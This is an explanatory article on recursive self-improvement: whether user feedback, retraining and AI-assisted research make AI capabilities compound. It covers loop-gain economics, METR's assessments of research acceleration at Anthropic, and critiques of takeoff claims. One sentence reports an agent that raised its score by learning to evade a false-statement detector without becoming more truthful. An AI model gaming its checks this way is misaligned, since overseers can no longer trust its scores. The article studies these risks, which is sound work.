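# Recursive self-improvement through use: whether feedback from users can make AI capabilities compound

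## What recursive self-improvement means, and where users enter the loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's capabilities help produce a more capable version of that system, which then helps produce the next. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as an engineering process in which a machine good enough at designing machines designs its own successor. Ordinary use offers another route. When people correct a chatbot's code, rate its answers or pay for a subscription, they provide data or money that can be used to improve it, and a better system may then attract more use. Capabilities might keep growing this way, or each round might add less than the one before, depending on how much further improvement each improvement causes.

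### Making and using a language model

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including computer code, but it does not consistently answer questions.

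During post-training, which shapes the model's habits, developers usually train it on examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a reward signal scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some scores come from a verifier, which is anything that checks an output independently of the model, such as a test suite that runs the code, a proof checker, or a competent person. Other scores come from preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will pick, then uses its predictions as the score. A user's thumbs-up counts as a preference because the user may not have checked the answer.

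The developer then fixes the weights and releases the model. Every customer uses the same weights, and conversations usually don't change them. Within a conversation, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies and any documents. Suppose a programmer mentions on Monday that her project's tests need an unusual command. The model can use the command as long as her message stays in the window. If she starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the model won't have the command unless software saved it and adds it to the new context window.

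That piece of software is part of the agent software, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model. Many engineers call all of this the harness or scaffolding. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "agent" only for a model inside a loop. The agent checks the state of its files and tools, acts, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Agent software consists of text and code, so both people and the agent can read and edit it. It can also greatly affect performance. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* mentions an experiment in which a model's pass rate rose from 40 to 62 percent with no change to the model itself.

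### From Good's machine to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

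Good's premises are hard to dispute, but they don't establish his conclusion. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the argument doesn't show how large the next improvement will be. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good needed something like this premise but did not argue for it.

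The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 on "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. Cunningham and colleagues say the phrase's origin is unclear, but that Yudkowsky popularised it and plausibly coined it. He added to Good's idea a distinction between getting better at tasks and getting better at improving. A chess program that wins more games has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if winning more games makes the program better at rewriting chess programs. He thought true recursive self-improvement would appear only after a seed AI had reached considerable general intelligence.

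Users play no part in the accounts of Good's machine or the seed AI, which improves by working on its own design. But recursive self-improvement doesn't have to exclude them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, interprets Good as describing feedback in technological development, which need not involve one program rewriting its own code. The feedback can run through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware. If those people can include engineers, there is no obvious reason they can't include users.

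### What people now mean by the term

In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, two researchers sort current uses of "recursive self-improvement" by how strong or autonomous the feedback must be. The loosest usage covers any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The note attributes this usage to Elon Musk, the web forum LessWrong and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Recursive self-improvement in this sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Cunningham and colleagues object that such a definition could apply to almost any technology, and they have a point, since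 smiths use hammers to make hammers.

According to the same METR note, the researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reserve it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", as quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations spanning some sixty years. But in the same month Clark wrote separately of a "maximalist" version, which matches that wording, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see a compounding speedup in their own productivity.

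The definition of recursive self-improvement largely determines whether user feedback can produce it, before anyone looks at evidence. If any feedback counts, a company that trains its next chatbot on this year's ratings is arguably practising recursive self-improvement already, and there is little left to investigate. If only full autonomy counts, the same company doesn't qualify however fast its models improve, because engineers still run the training, but a model that trained its successor on the same ratings without engineers would. Lambert's usage leaves the question open because it depends on the size of an effect.

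The two METR researchers reach a similar conclusion and drop the term for technical purposes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with others, instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used for training). This definition separates automating research from accelerating progress, which Good treated together. A company could hand all its research to machines and still see progress slow if each discovery were harder to make than the last. In user-driven loops, new users' contributions are part of the loop if they signed up because the service improved, but an outside input if they signed up for other reasons.

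Surveys of the technical literature emphasize what a system retains. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires a system to take part in modifying itself, retain the modification, and use the revised system in later improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds a stricter test of whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. A system that updates its memory a thousand times under one fixed rule fails this test, even if the memory is useful. MetaSkill-Evolve is intended to pass it by making quick updates to its skills at particular tasks and slower updates to a "meta-skill" that controls the process of improvement.

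The evidence that meets that stricter standard is limited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wen et al., 2026), a September preprint that has not been peer reviewed, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. Existing studies do not yet establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates. The survey identifies the central constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and the need for independent validation. Users would be supplying that feedback, so its quality matters more here than the number of people providing it.

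### When the change happens, and where it sits

A training-time improvement happens while a developer is building a successor model. A deployment-time improvement changes a system already in service. Chen and colleagues prefer "deployment-time" to the more common "inference-time" because some of these changes alter the model's weights, and some accumulate from one task to the next. They rank the changes by how long they last. A revised answer lasts only for the exchange that produced it, a weight update for a particular session lasts as long as the session, and an edit to the agent software can last indefinitely. Describing a change fully therefore means specifying both when it happens and which part of the system it changes.

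The programmer's message about her unusual test command stays in the context window and helps for the rest of the conversation. If the agent software saves it as a note, all her later conversations can start with it, but other users' conversations can't. The developer might instead collect her exchange along with millions of others and train the next model on them. That training changes the next model's weights, and every customer gets whatever general lesson survives, perhaps that an assistant should look up a project's test command before running anything. The model she is using stays the same. Updating the weights of the model in service could deliver the lesson sooner, but would change a product that people are relying on. Her subscription fee also helps buy chips used to train later models, which may never be trained on anything she wrote.

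| Loop | What users supply | When the change happens | Where the change sits | How it might feed the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and agent software | Corrections, documents, task outcomes | After release, often at once | The context window; saved notes, prompts, tools and code | A better-equipped agent finishes more tasks and saves better notes and tools |
| Retraining of the next model | Ratings, accepted edits, records of finished work | During training of the successor, on data from deployment | The successor's weights | A better model draws harder work, which leaves more informative records |
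| Continuous weight updates | The same records, in a steady stream | After release, while the model is in service | The weights of the model in use | The updated model's conversations become data for its next update |
| Revenue that buys compute | Payments | During later research and training | Chips and data centres first, later models' weights after that | A more capable product earns more, which pays for more compute |

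The retraining loop changes only the weights of a model still in training, though its use of deployment data can make it look as if the deployed model is learning. The loop therefore runs once per training cycle, however fast the data accumulate, and the developer can choose which records to include and test the new model before customers use it. Continuous updating shortens the wait between updates but leaves less time to select data and test.

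Revenue belongs in the table because use drives it, even though it involves no ratings or corrections. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their models, and they consider it self-evident that it is already under way within single companies, which can afford more chips and data as their AI improves and they grow.

The organisers of a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, describe loops that update weights, rewrite prompts or adapt controllers as moving from laboratories into production. Use of such a loop shows that somebody finds it worthwhile, but not that improvement in one round makes the next round more productive. The last column of the table covers this stronger condition, and each entry there is a conjecture. The programmer's saved command, for example, makes her assistant more useful but no better at deciding what to save.

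### Why this bears on catastrophic risk

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the results describe the specific weights and surrounding software that were tested. If the developer repeats the tests after each round of retraining, they also cover the changes that retraining makes. They don't cover saved memories, new tools or weight updates added while the system is in use. An old test remains a fair guide as long as these additions have little effect. But if their effects accumulate, a system could become able to carry out a long cyberattack months after testers found that it could not, and there might be no new release to prompt another test.

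The direction of the improvement also matters. In post-training, a developer chooses the reward signal, even if the choice turns out badly. User approval is a by-product of people doing their own work. A user may accept an edit because it is late in the day, or rate an answer highly because it agrees with him. When developers train on these records, such habits become part of the reward signal, though nobody chose them as a goal. Automated measures can go wrong in the same way. Gradient Flow describes an experiment in which an agent improved its score by learning to avoid a detector for false statements, without making fewer false statements.

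Public alarm is mostly about the fully autonomous version of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI values that goal but, as the Los Angeles Times reported, concedes that it has not yet found a safe way to reach it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the autonomous version as uncertain, given how current systems perform on long, complex tasks. But neither of the dangers just described requires autonomy, or even compounding improvement. Even if the gains shrink with each round of the loop, they can still add up to enough capability to push a system past a threshold it had not reached in testing.

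## When a feedback loop compounds, and how AI research measures against the test

Progress compounds, in the sense that matters for recursive self-improvement, only when an improvement feeds back to cause a larger one. A company can improve its models every year without any such feedback loop. It might buy chips and hire engineers at a constant rate, and its models might gain about the same amount each year. If it doubled its spending and the yearly gain doubled too, progress would be faster, but neither case requires one improvement to cause another.

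A chart of test scores can't show whether a feedback loop is compounding, since scores may rise steeply only because the budget is growing. To find out, researchers have to trace a single improvement through the loop and measure how much further improvement it produces.

### Following one improvement around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, a tool from economics, to measure feedback loops. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more use of a chatbot gives its developer 0.8 percent more usable data, the elasticity of data to use is 0.8. Elasticities multiply along a chain because each link scales the percentage change from the link before it.

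Suppose a developer makes its model 10 percent more capable by some means outside the user-driven loop, such as a larger training run. (The numbers in this example are invented.) People use the better model more, with an elasticity of 0.5, so use rises by 5 percent. New users ask many of the same questions as old ones, so usable data grow more slowly than use. With an elasticity of 0.8, data rise by 4 percent. Data raise capability with an elasticity of 0.2, so the next model gains a further 0.8 percent. The loop gain, the share of an improvement that returns after one trip around the loop, is the product of the three elasticities, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08.

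A second trip turns the 0.8 percent into 0.064 percent, and after that the effect is too small to notice. The whole series adds up to the initial improvement divided by one minus the loop gain, which here is 10 ÷ 0.92, or about 10.9 percent. The same sum for a stronger loop, and for one with a gain above 1, looks like this (the percentages are simply added, which is accurate enough while they are small):

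| | Loop gain 0.08 | Loop gain 0.3 | Loop gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Added by the first trip | 0.8% | 3% | 11% |
| Added by the second trip | 0.06% | 0.9% | 12.1% |
| Added by the third trip | 0.005% | 0.27% | 13.3% |
| Eventual total | about 10.9% | about 14.3% | no limit while the gain stays above 1 |

A loop gain of 0.3 is useful because it adds more than four points without extra work, but it doesn't compound, however long the loop runs. To get the gain above 1 with the first two links unchanged, the last elasticity would have to rise from 0.2 to more than 2.5, so that 1 percent more data made the model over 2.5 percent more capable. Compounding is particularly difficult in long loops because small losses at each link multiply. Three links with an elasticity of 0.9 each together return only 73 percent of what goes in.

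"10 percent more capable" has no clear meaning when the units of capability are arbitrary, but the loop gain can still be meaningful, as long as capability is measured in the same units at the start and end of the loop. Suppose the developer measured capability by the square of its old score. The elasticity of capability to data would double, to 0.4, and the elasticity of use to capability would halve, to 0.25. These changes cancel out, so the loop gain would stay at 0.08.

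An improvement may also feed back through more than one route, in which case the effects are added together. Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of AI research has two routes, both starting from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. On the direct route, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. On the indirect route, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find more algorithms. If the direct route has an elasticity of 0.4 and the two links of the indirect route have elasticities of 0.5 and 0.9, the total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.9), or 0.85.

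In the user example, a given amount of use supplied a given amount of data. Algorithms accumulate, so the elasticities in this model instead connect the stock of algorithms to the rate at which new improvements arrive. If the elasticities total less than 1, progress continues, but the percentage growth rate falls as the stock grows, unless somebody keeps adding researchers or chips. At exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, like that of savings at fixed interest. People say that such savings compound, but they are on the borderline of the stricter sense used here. Above 1, the growth rate rises even if outside inputs stay fixed, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

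Economists have estimated the elasticity of the direct route at well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Each advance makes the next one harder to find, and these industries have maintained their growth by adding more and more researchers. For the total elasticity in AI research to exceed 1, the route through capable models has to make up the difference.

### Hardening, delay and temporary takeoff

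Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same comparison as a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which spreads only if each case causes more than one new case. The number is the realized gain (how much an improvement in AI research ability raises later research productivity) divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. With the numbers above, the realized gain is 0.45 and the hardening rate is 0.6, which is 1 minus the direct route's 0.4, so the reproduction number is 0.75. This differs from the total of 0.85, but one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does.

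Burtsev calculates the realized gain by multiplying the potential gain by the fraction that survives evaluation, training and deployment. If an agent proposes a hundred good changes to a training program and the staff have time to test only thirty, the other seventy do nothing for the successor. The agent could double its output of good ideas without increasing the realized gain. A company with many people in the process could realize most of the potential gain if those people tested and merged changes efficiently, so autonomy isn't the deciding factor.

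The delay between an improvement and its return isn't part of the ratio, but it affects how quickly the consequences appear. Burtsev calculates that the speed of amplification can't exceed the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and six months between cycles, the effects of an improvement take at least 3.6 years to double. With one month between cycles, they could double in about seven months. If the reproduction number is below 1, a shorter delay only makes the same total arrive sooner. A developer that updates its model every week instead of every year might get its full 14.3 percent within a couple of months, but it would get nothing more after that.

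Money has a similar role in the basic version of his model. More researchers and chips speed everything up, including the hardening, so the ratio doesn't change. Progress can therefore be fast even with a reproduction number well below 1, while a loop that has only just passed 1 amplifies so slowly at first that nobody could tell it from ordinary growth.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially over long periods. In one of Burtsev's simulations without feedback, AI reaches a level he labels AGI (broad competence across economically or scientifically relevant tasks) after 24 years and a much higher level after 96. Adding feedback that never reaches a reproduction number of 1 brings these forward to about 21 and 74 years. Much stronger feedback shortens the gap between the two levels to less than six months. He chose the parameters to show different kinds of behaviour,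 and he notes that no direct estimates of the key ones exist, so the dates have no value as forecasts.

In all of these simulations the reproduction number eventually falls, because research gets harder as a given approach nears its limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. If software uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential speed, an AI can at most double that speed. A loop's reproduction number may rise above 1 for a while and drop back once the loop has used up such opportunities, and a new architecture may later create more. Crossing the threshold would be notable, but would not by itself imply an explosion.

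Burtsev adds that measuring one company at a time can miss compounding. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from improvements made at the other, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory would compound alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### The loop inside the AI companies

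The best-documented loop of this kind is inside AI companies, where researchers use current models to build the next ones. It doesn't need outside users, but people have tried to apply the test to it with actual numbers.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. From the historical relationship between training compute and index scores, they infer that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a one-point gain takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency. They also assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually yields 1 percent more efficiency, because efficiency, research staff and chips have all been growing about threefold a year. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each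 point of capability makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

The estimate of how much each point actually raises output relies on a survey, in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase by 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Sixteen successive increases of 9 percent multiply to about four, so each point seems to have raised output by about 9 percent. That is enough to produce around 0.6 of a further point. A loop with a gain of 0.6 would magnify outside improvements about two and a half times in the long run, but it would not compound.

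Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest part is the fourfold figure. That figure comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, and it concerns Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the index score in the calculation belongs to a different model. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because labour is only one of its inputs.

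Controlled trials have found much smaller gains. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI tools. In a later study (METR, 2026), returning developers finished about 18 percent faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4 percent faster, though neither speedup was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR suspected the true benefit was larger, because some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most had dropped out of the experiment. In a separate METR survey (2026), technical workers' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If the true figure at Anthropic were 2 instead of 4, each point of capability would bring only about 4 percent.

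Errors could also run the other way. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate covering pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list a more recent estimate of tenfold a year, which covers the whole development process. With that figure, and research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. But research inputs have probably grown faster as well, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. The comparison is therefore inconclusive, because replacing one plausible input with another reverses the result.

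The 9 percent is an average over sixteen points, and the later points probably contributed more. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which did almost nothing. Suppose the first ten points raised productivity by 5 percent each. To reach a fourfold total, the last six would have had to add about 16 percent each, just over the threshold. Nobody has measured the gain from each point, and a 9 percent average is consistent with either steady or rising gains. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining on current evidence, that it appears to be strengthening, and that they can't rule out it crossing the threshold soon.

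### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic has published the most detail about how much its models contribute to their own development. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines of code and not their value.

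How much an eightfold increase in code raises research output depends on the other work researchers do. METR (2026) published a calculation that assumes researchers used to spend half their time coding and can shift effort between coding and other tasks. Total output then rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If every piece of research instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, unlimited code that took no time to write could at most double a researcher's output, and nobody would have a use for more than twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, who made the calculation, prefers the first assumption but acknowledges that others at METR disagree. It is also possible that much of the extra code is worth less, as with exploratory tools that no one would have paid a person to write.

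The evidence that AI can do research is strongest where somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended project, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

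Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen poorly, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. On another 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, however, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude's judgment was improving, but it was still some way from being better than the researchers'.

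### Has research at Anthropic doubled in speed?

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. A confidential version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

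In a larger investigation that followed, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, put the current pace at about twice the earlier one. The main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

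The headline estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in ordinary work. Outsiders also can't examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment.

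In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to twelve times as fast, far more than was measured. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as the whole company's.

Even if the doubling is entirely real, it doesn't show a loop gain above 1. Suppose outside inputs (more people, more chips) would deliver ten points of progress a year on their own, and each point leads to another half point by helping researchers. The total settles at twenty points a year. A loop gain of 0.5 is therefore enough to double the pace, but not to keep increasing it. That figure is close to the 0.6 from the survey-based calculation, though both are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

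A gain that had just passed 1 could produce the same doubling, with more to follow. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, but the shape of the curve over a longer period would help. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, has compared several possible shapes for the trend in AI capabilities. In some, progress speeds up once and then continues at a constant rate, while in others it keeps accelerating. A loop with a gain below 1 fits the first kind, provided the gain has stopped rising. We would expect the second kind from compounding, although a developer whose spending grew ever faster could produce it too.

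Other causes could also explain a burst of progress. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in May 2026, well before METR's assessment, considered two. Mythos could simply have been a much larger model, as its fivefold price suggested, or its developers could have found a way to teach general skills for long tasks. Todd thought a research feedback loop was less likely. METR had access to data that Todd did not, and its attribution of most of the acceleration to AI now carries more weight. But METR based this attribution on informed judgment, and it also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the speedup, in late 2025.

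### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models have become central to building AI models but denies that this leads to a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop that amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency, and that friction undermines each of these conditions. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

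Part of the friction comes from how narrowly agents can optimize. An agent can lower a model's error on one test set by trial and error. Making a model more useful to people means improving many things at once without damaging any of them, which Lambert says is what makes the best researchers valuable. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by having agents select training data for small language models in five fields over five rounds, with the test results from each round available for the next. The best system raised scores on unseen questions by 2.3 points on average, but it lowered the mathematics scores of two of its three models and barely changed the third's. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the round that scored best on the agent's own feedback came before the last. The models were small, the training budget was tight and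 five rounds is a short run, but later rounds often undid earlier gains, as one would expect from Lambert's argument.

He also doubts that companies can make good use of agents in large numbers. A researcher may gain a lot by giving tasks to three or four of them, and some people can keep thirty or forty busy, but very few could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. The underlying reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one fifth of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than five times as fast, however quickly the rest gets done. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became the new bottleneck as Claude produced more of it. Spending more money also helps only up to a point. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early,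 then nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human labour kept producing returns for longer.

Lambert adds that people will continue to decide who gets computing resources, though he considers this a lesser friction. The experiments support his view that all of these frictions lower the loop gain. But his forecast of roughly linear progress holds only if the losses grow about as fast as the models improve. If METR's measurement is right, the models seem to have improved faster than the losses grew over the past year, which is some evidence against the forecast. However, Lambert did expect rapid progress in the short run, as researchers picked the easiest gains from a new tool, and a temporary doubling of pace would fit that account.

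### Data and compute as bottlenecks

Another objection is that AI research needs data and compute, which cleverness can't replace. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that when Anthropic published its figures in June, Matthew Barnett of MechanizeWork replied that "data and compute bottlenecks" stood in the way. Ideas in AI research need testing, and the tests use chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If agents produce ten times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. Some improvements are also useful only in very large training runs, so finding them faster won't help until the chips for those runs exist.

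Some researchers make a similar argument about data. They hold that most of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data, such as filtered web text and new exercises for reinforcement learning. A developer can filter its text well only once, so later gains must come from new material. If they are right, a smarter research assistant helps only as far as it can produce or find good data.

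Neither bottleneck has to be permanent. Researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do. AI systems may also help design training exercises, which would ease the shortage of data. Economists have tried to estimate from past spending how well extra research labour can substitute for experimental compute, but the results were inconclusive, so it isn't known how much limited compute constrains research.

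METR's investigators saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months. They also said that they had little confidence in this conclusion and that their understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suggests that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That inference requires the loop gain to keep rising past 1, and failing to find an obstacle is weak evidence that it will, especially since Anthropic redacted the analysis of obstacles. But forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. No published result either rules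 out acceleration or shows a gain above 1. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

### Where users could tip the balance

Because loop gains add, a weak user-driven loop could matter more beside a strong research loop than it would alone. If the research loop returns 0.6 of each improvement, an outside improvement eventually grows to 2.5 times its initial size. Adding the illustrative user loop of 0.08 raises this to about 3.1 times. If the research loop returned 0.95 instead, adding the same 0.08 would raise the total loop gain above 1.

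The addition is valid only if both loops improve the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Finding faster algorithms is a narrow skill that a company can train and score automatically, without customers. Users mostly bring other work, such as letters, spreadsheets and medical questions. If a model uses their corrections to get better at answering medical questions, it may attract more patients and doctors, but it won't get better at finding training algorithms unless some of what it learned carries over to that task.

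## Improvement without retraining: conversations, memory and agent software

The shortest user-driven loop runs inside a single conversation, through what researchers call in-context learning. A programmer might ask a chatbot for a function that reads dates from a spreadsheet and get one that treats 03/04 as 4 March. She replies that her office writes the day first. The software around the model adds her message to the transcript and runs the model on the whole transcript again. With the correction in its input, the model gives a higher probability to code that reads the day first, so the second function works, as do the next five.

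The weights haven't changed, so when she closes the conversation the correction is lost unless some piece of software has saved it.

### Can a user talk a chatbot into recursive self-improvement?

A user might try to make a chatbot more capable by asking it to criticise its own reasoning, write better rules for thinking, and use those rules in the next round of criticism. After some weeks, the chatbot may describe itself as far more capable than when it started, and the user may conclude that he has set off recursive self-improvement. The idea has some logic, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next, and a better answer could help produce a better one still.

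A chatbot's claim that it has become more intelligent during a conversation is poor evidence that it has. A language model continues text, so after a long transcript about its growing intelligence, it is likely to report more growth whether or not anything has changed. A fairer test would use problems with known answers that the conversation never touched. The user could give them to the model in a fresh conversation and in a copy of the long one, then have someone mark the answers without knowing which conversation they came from. If the answers from the long conversation were better, its transcript would contain useful instructions that the user could save and reuse. That would be a real improvement, though only for people who had the transcript. To show that the improvement was recursive, the user would also have to show that the improved chatbot wrote better instructions than the original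 had.

The nearest thing to such a test is *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, September 2025). The study gave four models 50 tasks in each of three fields (scientific ideas, data-science code and very hard competition mathematics), with twelve turns per task. After the first turn, a model saw only its own previous answer and a short instruction. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it" or "refine it". Others asked for a particular kind of change, such as ideas that were more novel or more practical, code that was faster or more readable, or mathematics with more detailed steps or a different method.

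The models did worst at coding. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90 percent of problems at the first turn in one condition, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions, their programs grew to more than thirty times the original length while the underlying logic hardly changed. When the models worked on ideas, asking for novelty raised originality in the early turns but lowered feasibility later, while asking for practicality brought Claude near-perfect feasibility scores by the eighth turn. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly repeated itself at increasing length.

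In mathematics, by contrast, Llama's accuracy climbed from 6.9 percent to 40.5 percent over the twelve turns, and most of the new correct solutions across the models appeared in the last five. The results depended heavily on the instruction. Llama finished at about 82 percent when the prompt asked it to elaborate on each step, 34 percent when the prompt was "improve it", and no more than 22 percent when the prompt asked for a different method.

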